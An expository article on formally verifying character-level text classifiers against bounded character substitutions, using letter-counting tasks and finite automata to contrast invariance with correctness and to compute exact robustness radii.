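# Formal robustness of text classifiers to character substitution, and letter counting as a test case

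## Character-level classifiers, regular languages and verification

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", or the topic of a news story. A character-level classifier is a neural network that does this by taking the text as a sequence of single characters rather than words. Changing one letter can sometimes change the label. The classifier is robust at a given text if an adversary cannot change its label by replacing up to a fixed number of characters. The robustness is formal when a mathematical proof covers every permitted replacement.

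The networks come from machine learning and the proofs from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct. Automata theory supplies tasks, such as counting letters, where anyone can work out the right answer for any string.

### From a string to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so each character must first become a vector. The simplest way is one-hot encoding, which Bollig (2026) defines in *Verification of Neural Networks*, lecture notes on the theory of the field. For an alphabet of m characters, each character gets its own vector of m entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. With the 26 lower-case letters, the string "banana" becomes six vectors of 26 entries each, or 156 numbers, six of which are 1. Replacing a letter with a different one changes exactly two of those numbers. Every pair of different letters is equally far apart,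 so "e" is no nearer to "a" than "x" is.

Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built what they described as the first convolutional network to work on characters alone. It uses an alphabet of 70 characters and a fixed input length of 1,014. The network ignores anything beyond that length and encodes any character outside the alphabet, including the space, as a vector of zeros. These choices make it robust to some substitutions. Replacing a character after position 1,014 cannot change the output, and neither can replacing a space with a symbol outside the alphabet, because both are encoded as zeros.

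Character-level networks were appealing partly because they could learn misspellings and emoticons along with everything else, but they needed a great deal of data. On a news dataset with 120,000 training texts, the best character-level network had an error rate of 9.51%, against 7.64% for the best method based on counting words and short word sequences. With 3.6 million Amazon reviews, the character-level network did better, at 4.93% against 7.98%.

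One-hot vectors grow with the alphabet. For Chinese characters they become prohibitively large, as *Which Encoding is the Best for Text Classification* (2017) points out; among the alternatives it compares, one-hot encoding of the underlying bytes gave consistently competitive results for convolutional networks. (A Chinese character usually takes up several bytes, so replacing one character can then alter several positions of the input.)

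Another remedy is an embedding, which gives each character a shorter vector of real numbers, usually learned in training. If a matrix E has one column per character, multiplying E by a one-hot vector picks out that character's column. One-hot encoding is the special case in which E is the identity matrix. Learned columns are not equally spaced, so some replacements move the input much further than others. Most points between the columns correspond to no character, which complicates proofs.

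The last layer of the network produces one number per label, called the class score, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. The layers between the input and the last layer have to combine information from different character positions, and the three common architectures do this differently.

A convolutional network applies the same small window of weights at every position in the string, so a pattern such as "ana" produces the same response wherever it occurs. In Zhang and colleagues' network, the windows span seven positions in the first two layers and three in the next four. Pooling steps keep only the largest of every three neighbouring values. The sixth layer ends with 34 positions, down from 1,014. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, then turn those into class scores.

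A recurrent network goes through the string from left to right and carries along a vector h, the hidden state. At each step it computes a new state from the old one and the current character x:

h_t = f(W·h_{t−1} + U·x_t + b)

Here W, U and b are learned weights and f is a fixed non-linear function. An output layer computes the scores from the last hidden state. Bollig remarks that such a network amounts to an automaton with infinitely many states, since h can be any vector of real numbers.

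A transformer processes all positions at once. It adds a vector encoding the position to each character's embedding, then applies attention. For each position, attention computes weights over all positions in the string, which sum to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors computed from the characters there. If the weights are equal and the averaged quantity is 1 for an "a" and 0 for any other letter, the result for "banana" is 3/6. Averaging therefore gives the proportion of a's, and a fixed threshold on that proportion corresponds to different counts at different string lengths. To count letters, a transformer has to compensate for this, for instance by using the length of the string.

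### A task with a known answer

The running example from here on is deciding whether a string contains at least two a's, with "banana" as the string. Unlike whether a film review is positive, this property has an exact definition.

In formal language theory a language is simply a set of strings over some alphabet. A regular expression describes such a set by building it up from single letters with three operations: choice between two expressions, concatenation (one after the other), and the star, which allows zero or more repetitions. A language is regular if some regular expression describes it. Writing Σ for "any letter of the alphabet", the expression for the task is

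Σ\* a Σ\* a Σ\*

It matches any string that consists of zero or more letters, an "a", zero or more letters, another "a", and whatever follows. "Banana" matches, for example as b·a·n·a·na, and any two of its three a's would work.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA), or finite automaton for short, defines a language as the set of strings it accepts. It has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and character. It reads a string once, one character at a time, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Stephen Kleene proved that finite automata and regular expressions define exactly the same languages.

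Three states are enough to check for "at least two a's". State 0 means that the automaton has read no "a" yet, state 1 that it has read exactly one, and state 2, the only accepting state, that it has read two or more. An "a" moves the automaton from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. Every other letter leaves the state unchanged, and no letter leads out of state 2. On "banana", the automaton starts in state 0, is in states 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 after the six letters, and accepts the word.

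| Character | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| n | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 2 |
| n | 2 | 2 |
| a | 2 | 2 |

The automaton ends in state 2 and accepts. The fourth letter has already decided the matter.

An automaton for "at least two a's" needs three states, because the empty string, "a" and "aa" must lead to different states. The string "aa" is in the language while the other two are not, and adding one more "a" gives an accepted string from "a" but not from the empty string. By the same reasoning, "at least k a's" takes k + 1 states. The set of strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's is not regular, because the number of a's has no upper limit and a finite set of states cannot keep track of an arbitrarily large number.

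Regular languages are a convenient benchmark because the true label of any string can be computed in one pass. An algorithm can also decide whether two automata accept exactly the same strings, and nothing comparable exists for sentiment.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network satisfies a given property on every input in a given set. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) brought this approach to text classification, and an example from its sentiment experiments shows how verification differs from the alternatives. The classifier correctly labels the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." as negative. The question is whether up to three typing errors can change that label, when each letter has one permitted replacement, a neighbour on the keyboard.

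An ordinary test runs the network on the original sentence. An attack uses a heuristic to search the misspelt versions for one that flips the answer. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that sentence, but a failed search shows very little, because the heuristic may have missed a misspelling that works. Here, the HotFlip attack found nothing, although changing "seen" to "sern" turns the prediction positive.

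Exhaustive search found that error. The sentence has 26 letters, so there are 26 versions with one error, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, and running the network on all 2,951 settles the question. Over a whole test set, the difference between attack and exhaustive search can be large. Huang and colleagues examined one network that had been adversarially trained, meaning that its training data included misspellings produced by the attack. It kept the right answer on 74.9% of test sentences under HotFlip and on 25.8% under exhaustive search. These were shallow networks, and the size of the gap may differ in others, but accuracy cannot be higher under exhaustive search than under an attack, because the attack tries only some of the same misspellings.

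A proof is meant to give the same certainty as the exhaustive search without checking each input. The usual method encloses all the permitted inputs in a larger region of vectors that is easier to calculate with, then bounds the class scores over the entire region at once. If the correct label scores highest everywhere in the region, it also scores highest for every misspelling inside it. A proof that no input in the stated set changes the classifier's answer is called a certificate.

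A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. A sound verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case with either a proof or a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails. Completeness often depends on the type of network. The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, describe it as always sound but complete only for networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Their description appears in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on the field's annual competition by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

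An incomplete verifier may return "unknown". Suppose it encloses all the one-letter variants of "banana" in a region of vectors and finds that the wrong label wins at a point halfway between the codes for "a" and "e". The proof fails because it requires the right label to win throughout the region, but the point is not a counterexample because no string has that code. The calculation leaves open whether the network classifies every real variant correctly or errs on one of them. A complete verifier that runs out of time also leaves this question open.

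In the competition's scoring, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the true answer in advance, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers then run through the network. This rule is sensible, but a false "holds" may still go unnoticed unless another tool finds an input that refutes it, whereas a single run exposes a false counterexample. The case for a tool's soundness therefore has to rest on the mathematics of its method and the care taken in its implementation, with a good competition record as supporting evidence at most.

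Verified accuracy is the share of test strings that a network answers correctly with a certificate. It counts every "unknown" as a miss, so it is a lower bound on the share that an exhaustive search would confirm. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on that share. When the two figures are close, the true share is known to within a narrow range.

Complete verification is computationally hard, and for some questions it is impossible. Bollig shows that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input with a given forbidden behaviour is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. For recurrent networks, he proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether the network accepts at least one string. This second result concerns strings of every length. The variants of "banana" within a few replacements all have six letters and are finite in number, so in principle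 each can be tested. In practice, there can be too many to test. For one sentence in the sentiment test set of Huang and colleagues, three typing errors allowed 1,436,026 variants, even with only one permitted replacement per letter.

Verification requires a property to prove, and for most networks nobody can specify exactly which answers are correct. Bollig illustrates this with an image classifier, noting that it is extremely hard to write down exactly when a picture represents a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Verification therefore usually falls back on robustness, which compares the network's answers with one another and needs no definition of a dog. For "at least two a's", however, a three-state automaton defines the correct answer. This raises the question of whether a verifier should prove that the network's answer stays the same when characters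 in "banana" are replaced, or that it stays correct, even where a replacement changes the correct answer. Since the automaton already does the task perfectly, it is also an open question what a proof about a network that does it shows about networks that read real text.

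## What a substitution budget specifies

Verifiers usually prove that a text classifier's answer stays the same when an adversary replaces a limited number of characters. For a string x of n characters, the classifier computes a score s_y(x) for each label y. The substitution budget δ is the largest number of positions at which the adversary may replace the character. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ, so "banana" and "bandna" are at distance 1. The substitution ball around x is the set of all strings of length n within Hamming distance δ of x, including x itself.

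Write c for the label that scores highest on x. The classifier has the invariance property at x if c also scores highest on every other string in the ball. In symbols, for every x′ in the ball and every label y other than c,

s_c(x′) > s_y(x′)

All these inequalities reduce to a question about one number. The margin at x′ is the score of c minus the best score among the other labels:

m(x′) = s_c(x′) − max_{y≠c} s_y(x′)

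The invariance property holds exactly when the smallest margin in the ball is above zero. Suppose a network scores "banana" at 2.1 for "at least two a's" and 0.4 for "fewer than two", a margin of 1.7. If the smallest margin of any string in the ball is 0.3, the property holds, but if it is −0.2, the string with that margin is a counterexample. The lowest margin an attack finds is only an upper bound on the smallest margin. A verifier calculates a lower bound, which proves the property if it is positive.

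Huang and colleagues set c to the true label, so a network that misclassifies the original sentence fails before any characters are substituted. If c were the network's own answer, a network that labels every text "positive" would be perfectly robust.

### How many strings the ball contains

With an alphabet of k letters, there are C(n,i) ways to choose i positions out of n, and each chosen position can take any of k − 1 other letters. The ball therefore contains

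Σ_{i=0}^{δ} C(n,i)·(k−1)^i

strings. For "banana" and 26 letters, this gives 1 + 6·25 = 151 strings at δ = 1. At δ = 2, another 15·625 = 9,375 bring the total to 9,526, and at δ = 3 it is 322,026. A budget of six covers all 308,915,776 six-letter strings, and the only classifiers that pass are those that give every one of them the same label.

Most work on typing errors uses a smaller set of replacements, limited to keys near the correct one on the keyboard. If each letter has r permitted replacements, r takes the place of k − 1 in the formula. Huang and colleagues set r = 1, which is why their 26-letter sentence had only 2,951 variants at δ = 3. With all 25 other letters available, it would have about 40.8 million. Their news texts are longer, so even with r = 1 the largest ball has 260,282 strings at δ = 2, and they could not extend the exhaustive search beyond that.

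Neighbouring keys are a fair first guess at the wrong letters people type, but allowing only one neighbour per letter leaves out many real errors. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, analysed an old collection of 60,000 wrong-letter errors. In 43% of them the typist had hit the next key in the same row, and in 15% the next key in the same column. Another 10% were mirror-image errors, in which the typist used the matching finger of the wrong hand, such as typing "d" for "k". Beginners typed "d" for "k" 46 times in one class exercise, and no set of neighbouring keys would include that error. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) found that both keyboard proximity and phonetics drive substitutions.

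### Four accuracies

The invariance property concerns one string, so to describe a whole network, researchers report the share of test strings that pass some check. They use four such shares.

- Nominal accuracy counts the strings that the network labels correctly as they stand.
- Adversarial accuracy counts those that it labels correctly both as they stand and after a particular attack has done its best.
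- Exhaustive accuracy counts those for which it gives the correct label on every string in the ball.
- Verified accuracy counts those for which a verifier has produced a certificate that it does so.

The name "exhaustive accuracy" comes from Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni's *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). They prefer this measure to adversarial accuracy because it does not depend on the choice of attack. Huang and colleagues call the same quantity "oracle accuracy".

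The four figures always come in the same order:

verified ≤ exhaustive ≤ adversarial ≤ nominal

Certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, because a sound verifier certifies a string only if the network classifies every string in the ball correctly, and the ball contains everything the attack can try. Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because it also requires the right label on the original string. These inequalities can fail if the attack exceeds the budget or the figures come from different test strings. They can also fail if certificates hold only with high probability, as in *AdaptDel* (2025), because a few certificates may then be false.

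The difference between nominal and adversarial accuracy is the share of strings that the classifier labels correctly until the attack alters them. The difference between adversarial and exhaustive accuracy is the share that have a damaging variant the attack missed. The difference between exhaustive and verified accuracy is the share that are robust but that the verifier could not prove robust, so a large difference there means that the proof method is weak or poorly suited to the network.

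Huang and colleagues' 2019 sentiment classifiers had the following accuracies under the HotFlip attack at δ = 3, with one neighbouring key per letter.

| Training data | Nominal | Adversarial | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Plus random misspellings | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Plus misspellings found by HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |

Training on HotFlip's misspellings more than doubled adversarial accuracy, but exhaustive accuracy rose by only 15.5 points, and the gap between them grew from 26.2 points to 49.1. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore protection against HotFlip itself. On news topics with δ = 2, the network trained this way did much better, with 85.5% accuracy under attack and 81.6% under exhaustive search. Adversarial accuracy alone doesn't show whether the gap is large or small.

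### Edit distance and synonyms

Substitution never changes the length of a string, but many typos do. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) counts repeated and omitted letters as typos, along with hits on nearby keys. The usual measure that covers them is edit (or Levenshtein) distance, the smallest number of character replacements, insertions and deletions that turn one string into another. "Bananas" is at edit distance 1 from "banana" but lies outside the substitution ball around "banana", however large the budget.

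For strings of equal length, the edit distance is never greater than the Hamming distance, because replacing every character that differs turns one string into the other. The edit distance can be much smaller. For example, moving the first letter of "banana" to the end gives "ananab", which differs at all six positions but takes only two edits, a deletion and an insertion. Robustness up to edit distance δ therefore implies robustness to δ substitutions, but the converse is false.

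At edit distance 1, "banana" has 150 variants by replacement, 6 by deletion and 176 by insertion. Counting the original, the ball contains 333 strings, compared with 151 if only replacement is allowed. Larger balls are harder to count because different edits can produce the same string; deleting either "l" from "hello" gives "helo". *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general upper bound on the number of strings, which is 351 for the ball around "banana".

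Substitutions are often a minority of real errors. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* (Ingels, 1996) reports a study of more than 50,000 misspellings in scientific databases, in which 34% were deletions, 27% insertions and 19% substitutions. Another 12.5% were transpositions such as "recieve", each of which counts as two substitutions in a budget. The share of substitutions also varies with the typist's skill. In Grudin's data, they made up 75% of beginners' errors, but between 4% and 69% of the errors made by six professional typists.

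Many verifiers cover only substitution, partly because the standard method of calculating bounds needs an input of fixed length. Insertions and deletions change the length, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Other methods can handle them. *AdaptDel* defines its distance over any chosen subset of the three operations, and choosing substitution alone gives the Hamming distance. (With deletion alone, "banana" can become "banna" but not the other way round, so the result is not always a distance in the mathematical sense.) Considering only substitutions does not always make certification easier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a bound for classifiers that delete parts of the text at random, and it is the same for r substitutions as for r edits of any kind.

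A budget must also specify its unit. *CluCERT* (2025) uses the Hamming distance too, but counts modified tokens, the words or word fragments into which a language model divides its input. Three changed tokens may contain a dozen changed letters, so a radius of 3 in *CluCERT* is not comparable with δ = 3 here.

Synonym substitution replaces whole words, using a list of alternatives for each. In *S-GBT* (2026), a word's list contains the words whose numerical representations are nearest to its own, up to a maximum distance. There is no total budget, so the adversary may replace every word in the sentence at once. A sentence of 20 words with eight synonyms each has 9^20 variants, or about 12 billion billion. Huang and colleagues also tested synonyms but kept a budget, and their largest ball at δ = 3 had 5,136 sentences. Whether such a specification can be trusted depends on the lists, because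 if "good" has "bad" on its list, the property requires the same label for opposite reviews.

### What the adversary may change

A similar problem arises with letters. Replacing one letter turns the negative review "the film is not worth seeing" into the positive review "the film is now worth seeing". If any letter may replace any other, the second sentence is in the ball of the first at δ = 1. A classifier that labels the first sentence correctly must then mislabel the second to satisfy the invariance property.

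Unrestricted replacement is nevertheless common in character-level attacks. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes it as the simplest and most effective choice for the adversary, and notes that such attacks are designed only to keep the change small, not to preserve meaning. Restricting replacements to neighbouring keys prevents "not" from becoming "now", since "t" and "w" are not adjacent, but it still allows other changes that produce real words. "Love" can become "live", and changing "your" to "tour" caused one of the errors that Huang and colleagues found in their exhaustive search.

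Some restrictions are more deliberate. In *HotFlip*, the paper that introduced the attack, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) rejected any change that produced a word in the vocabulary. This rules out changing "not" to "now", but a real word missing from the vocabulary would still get through. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) allowed edits only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and excluded stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "and". These rules protect "not" from any change, including to "npt", an ordinary typo that readers would still understand, so a certificate under them gives no assurance about that typo.

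A budget must also specify whether spaces and punctuation can be substituted. If a space may replace a letter, three substitutions can erase "not". If a letter may replace a space, one substitution can join two words. Ingels considers both unlikely as accidents because of the shape and position of the space bar, so a specification meant for careless typists loses little by excluding spaces. The same specification may miss a great deal when someone is trying to evade a filter. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues found that defences that correct typos before classification worked only under strict limits on the attacker, such as a ban on adding or removing spaces. Relaxing a single limit could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%. Digits are a worse case than spaces or punctuation, because the context may not reveal that "9/10" has become "1/10".

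The budget can apply to the whole text or to each word. With a budget of three for the text, the adversary can change three letters in one word and turn "a bad film" into "a fun film". A limit of one letter per word would prevent that, but without a limit for the text as well, every word could contain an error. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020) tried something similar by swapping two adjacent letters in every word, found that the text sometimes became difficult even for people, and ended up altering 7.1% of the words. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni's specification language can combine such limits. It gives each kind of change its own budget and uses a regular expression to define where that change may occur. For example, a specification could allow up to three letters to change, but only in words of four letters or more.

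The same δ is a far harder test for short texts, since three substitutions change half of "banana" but only 0.3% of a text of 1,014 characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues made the budget proportional, at 10% of the characters. That allows no substitutions in "banana" and 101 in the long text, enough to rewrite every "not" in it. Their attack usually needed fewer, and changed 4.18% of characters on average to make the network misclassify a text with at least 50% confidence. I would not call either rule right in general. A fixed budget suits the question of what a few slips can do, while a proportional one suits a typist with a steady error rate.

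### Whether typos leave the true label alone

All of these restrictions support the assumption that no permitted change alters the true label. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni make this true by definition, defining the set of variants as strings that should receive the same label. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) tests the assumption instead, calling a changed text valid if people still give it the original label. That study concerned changes of whole words, but its definition works equally well for letters.

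The best direct evidence for typos comes from Ebrahimi and colleagues, who asked crowd workers to assign topics to 600 news texts. The attack had altered half of the texts so that the network misclassified them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean texts and 85.71% on the altered ones, so people can evidently understand misspellings that cause a network to misclassify a text. This is to be expected because most misspellings are not words, so a reader notices the error and can usually guess what the writer meant. Ingels reports that Peterson generated all 205 million single-error mistypings of a list of about 370,000 words and found that only 0.5% were other words on the list.

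That percentage gives every word equal weight, but common words are short and have many similarly spelled neighbors. When Peterson weighted the words by how often they occur, the share rose to as much as 16%. Peterson's *A note on undetected typing errors* therefore recommends small, topic-specific word lists for spelling programs, so that fewer errors pass as words. The crowd workers' results are limited in a similar way, because the attack was not allowed to produce vocabulary words and they never saw a "not" that had become "now". A single word also often determines the verdict of a short review but rarely the topic of a news story.

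More seriously, both kinds of evidence concern what usually happens, while the invariance property covers every string in the ball. "The film is not worth seeing" has 23 letters and so 575 variants with one wrong letter. Nearly all of them are harmless, but changing "not" to "now" reverses the meaning, which makes the premise false for this sentence. A classifier that labeled all 576 strings as a careful person would, including that one, would therefore fail the test. Exhaustive accuracy would count the sentence as a failure, and no sound verifier could certify the classifier on it.

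A certificate can even be evidence of a fault. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proved for some film reviews that replacing any single word with any other, synonym or not, would leave the network's answer unchanged. This is correct for a long review that praises a film in ten different ways, but if a review's verdict depends on one word, the same proof would show that the network ignores the verdict. Somebody has to read a real review to know which case applies, whereas the automaton can determine this for "at least two a's".

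## Letter counting: when a substitution should change the answer

Substituting one letter in "banana" cannot change whether it has at least two a's, but about half of all single substitutions change whether it has an even number of them. Requiring the same answer throughout the substitution ball therefore makes sense only for the first question. Because counting tasks have an exact rule for the right answer, we can calculate for each string how many substitutions the requirement can cover before the right answer changes.

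### Four counting tasks

An automaton needs k + 1 states to recognize "at least k a's" and one more to recognize "exactly k a's", because it needs a state for words with too many. The automaton for "exactly two a's" has states 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 3 means "three or more". Each "a" moves it up one state until it reaches state 3, which it never leaves, and only state 2 is accepting. "Banana" ends in state 3, so the automaton rejects it. The regular expression for "exactly two a's" is N\* a N\* a N\*, where N is any letter except "a".

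Checking whether a word has an even number of a's (parity) takes only two states, "even" and "odd". The automaton starts in "even", the accepting state, and switches states at every "a". The corresponding regular expression is (N\* a N\* a)\* N\*. "Banana" has three a's, so the automaton ends in "odd" and rejects it. Similarly, an automaton with m states in a circle can track the remainder when the number of a's is divided by m.

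No finite automaton recognises "more a's than b's". An automaton has finitely many states, so two of the strings "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on must lead to the same state. If the shorter one has i a's and we add i b's to the end of both, the shorter string has equal numbers of a's and b's and should be rejected, while the longer one still has more a's and should be accepted. But the automaton reads the same b's from the same state, so it ends in the same state for both strings and misclassifies one of them.

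Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, class parity as regular and "more 1s than 0s" as deterministic context-free, a larger class whose machines have an unlimited stack for memory. Comparing two letter counts is still not especially hard. A single counter that goes up at each "a" and down at each "b" is enough, and Yang and Chiang (2024) prove in *Counting Like Transformers* that transformers can carry out a logic for comparing letter counts that covers this task.

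The impossibility also holds only if strings can be arbitrarily long. In a six-letter string, the difference between the two counts lies between −6 and 6, so 13 states are enough. All strings in a substitution ball have the same length, so a finite automaton can decide even "more a's than b's" there.

### Invariance and agreement

"Banana" has three a's. One substitution leaves at least two of them, so a classifier for "at least two a's" should give the same answer on all 151 strings in the ball at δ = 1. With two substitutions, the adversary can replace two of the a's. There are three ways to choose them and 25² ways to replace them, so 1,875 of the 9,526 strings in the ball at δ = 2 contain only one "a". A classifier that answers "at least two" on "banana" and is invariant at δ = 2 must be wrong on all 1,875.

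A single substitution can change whether a word has an odd or even number of a's. Of the 150 single substitutions in "banana", which has three a's, 75 replace an "a" with another letter and 3 replace another letter with an "a". These 78 make the number of a's even, and the remaining 72 leave it odd. A classifier that is invariant at δ = 1 gives all 151 strings the same label, so it is wrong on 78 of them if that label is "odd" and on the other 73, including "banana" itself, if it is "even".

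Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable whenever strings of the same length have different right answers. Replacing one letter at a time turns any string into any other of the same length, so a classifier that was invariant at δ = 1 at every string of that length would have to give them all the same label. But if two of the strings have different right answers, at least one of the replacements between them must change the right answer. For "at least two a's", a single replacement can change the answer only for strings with exactly one or two a's, such as "bandit" and "panda". For parity, it can change the answer for every string except the empty one.

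The agreement property compares the classifier's answers with the true labels, not just with one another as the invariance property does. It holds at x if f(x′) = t(x′) for every x′ in the ball around x, where f(x′) is the classifier's answer on x′ and t(x′) is the true label.

If the true label is constant over the ball and the classifier is right about x, invariance and agreement are equivalent. If the label is constant but the classifier is wrong about x, it can still be invariant by giving the same wrong answer everywhere in the ball. If the true label changes anywhere in the ball, no classifier can have both properties, because agreement requires at least two different answers and invariance allows only one.

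Verified accuracy can therefore rank a wrong classifier above a perfect one, since it treats the original string's label as correct throughout the ball. On parity at δ = 1, a perfect classifier scores 0% because it correctly changes its answer when a substitution changes the parity. A program that always answers "odd" scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers of odd and even strings, at any budget.

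The exact radius of a string is the largest budget at which its true label cannot change, which is one less than the smallest number of substitutions that changes it. Requiring invariance is reasonable up to this radius. The four tasks compare as follows for "banana" and an alphabet of 26 letters.

| Task | States needed | True answer | Single substitutions that change it | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
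| At least two a's | 3 | yes | 0 of 150 | 1 |
| Exactly two a's | 4 | no | 75 of 150 | 0 |
| An even number of a's | 2 | no | 78 of 150 | 0 |
| More a's than b's | no finite number | yes | 3 of 150 | 0 |

In the last row, the only substitutions that work replace one of the three a's with a "b", leaving two of each. An attack that tried substitutions at random would usually miss all three. The number of states doesn't indicate how fragile the answer is, since the task whose answer changes most easily has the smallest automaton in the table.

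*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a specification between invariance and agreement. The adversary can go as far as the nearest string with a different true label, but an altered string counts against the network only if its true label is unchanged. For substitutions in "banana", this rule tests parity on the 72 variants that keep the number of a's odd and excludes the other 78. That removes the contradiction, but the program that always answers "odd" still passes at "banana" and at every other odd string. It would fail a separate condition in the paper, which requires the network and the automaton to give the same answer on all strings.

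### Computing the exact radius

For simple counts, a formula is enough to find the exact radius. Suppose a string has c a's and the task is "at least k a's". If c is k or more, the adversary has to remove c − k + 1 of them to change the label, so the exact radius is c − k. If c is less than k, the adversary has to add k − c, so the exact radius is k − c − 1, provided the string is long enough to hold k a's. If it is shorter, no number of substitutions can change the label. For "exactly k a's", the exact radius is 0 when c = k and |c − k| − 1 otherwise, again provided the string is long enough to hold k a's.

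A short algorithm gives the answer for any finite automaton. Let x_1, …, x_n be the letters of the string, and let d_i(q) be the fewest substitutions in the first i letters that bring the automaton to state q. The automaton begins in its start state, so d_0 is 0 for that state and infinite for every other state.

Now consider any string of i + 1 letters that brings the automaton to a state q′. Its first i letters lead to some state q, and its last letter, σ, leads from q to q′. The number of substitutions it contains is the number in the first i letters, plus 1 if σ differs from x_{i+1}. What happens at the last step depends on the earlier letters only through q, so for each q it is best to get there as cheaply as possible, at a cost of d_i(q). The cheapest way to reach q′ is then the best choice of q and σ:

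d_{i+1}(q′) = min { d_i(q) + [σ ≠ x_{i+1}] : the letter σ leads from q to q′ }

The square bracket is 1 if the two letters differ and 0 if they match. After the last letter, the smallest d_n among the states that give the opposite answer is the number of substitutions needed to change the label. Subtracting 1 gives the exact radius.

For "at least two a's" on "banana", the values develop like this.

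| After reading | State 0 (no a's) | State 1 (one a) | State 2 (two or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| b | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| ba | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ban | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| bana | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| banan | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| banana | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The entry for state 1 after "bana" is the smallest number of substitutions that leaves a single "a" in that prefix. It is 1, because replacing either "a" and keeping the other is enough. In the last row, the rejecting states 0 and 1 have entries 3 and 2. The smaller is 2, so the exact radius is 1. Tracing the choices back from that 2 also produces an altered string, such as "bonona".

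The number of steps is proportional to the length of the string times the number of transitions in the automaton. "Banana" takes 6 · 3 · 26 = 468 steps. A text of 1,014 characters over an alphabet of 70 takes 212,940, whereas it has about 2.4 billion variants with exactly two substitutions. One run also gives the answer for every substitution budget.

If the adversary may use only some replacements, such as neighbouring keys, the only change is that the minimum runs over the permitted letters, but the result may be quite different. For example, two substitutions can give "bonny" two a's if any letter may replace any other. With neighbouring keys alone, its label can never change, because none of its letters is next to "a" on an English keyboard.

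The algorithm comes from research on error correction, which long predates neural network verification. The problem is to repair a string that breaks the rules of a language with as few changes as possible. *Small-Space Algorithms for the Online Language Distance Problem for Palindromes and Squares* (2023) traces this "language distance problem" to Aho and Peterson in the early 1970s. For finite automata, Allauzen and Mohri, in *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton* (2009), credit the first algorithm to Wagner. His *Order-n correction for regular languages* (1974) shows how to find the nearest string in a regular language in time proportional to the length of the input, and suggests spelling correction as one use. Wagner and Seiferas studied the same problem for automata with a counter, which can recognise "more a's than b's", in *Correcting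 Counter-Automaton-Recognizable Languages* (1978).

Wagner counted insertions and deletions as well. Van Hoeve, Pesant and Rousseau count only substitutions in *On Global Warming (Softening Global Constraints)*, a paper on staff rosters. An automaton describes the permitted sequences of shifts, and they score a bad roster by the number of shifts that somebody has to change. They draw a graph with one copy of every state for each position in the sequence. An arrow from one position to the next has length 0 if it uses the given letter and 1 if it needs a different one, so the length of the shortest path to an accepting state is the Hamming distance to the language. The values d_i(q) are the lengths of the shortest paths to each copy.

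All arrows in this graph point forward, so a single pass is enough. An insertion moves the automaton to a new state without using up a letter of the original string, so it adds arrows within one position. These arrows can form loops, and finding the shortest path then requires a slower, general method. Allowing insertions may still be worthwhile, as an example from van Hoeve and colleagues shows. If every run of a's and every run of b's must have length two, the roster "abbaabbaab" is five substitutions away from a valid one, because correcting each run spoils the next. Adding an "a" at the front and dropping the last "b" repairs it in two edits.

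The algorithm that corrects errors by moving a string into a language can also find the exact radius of an accepted string, which depends on how far the string is from leaving the language. Exchanging the automaton's accepting and non-accepting states gives an automaton for the complement, the set of all strings that the original rejects, and the algorithm can then be run on that. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, use this construction to check how stable an automaton's answers are, for automata that read sequences of numbers. Their check is exact for the automaton, but if the automaton only approximates a network it was learned from, the network may still change its answer where the automaton does not.

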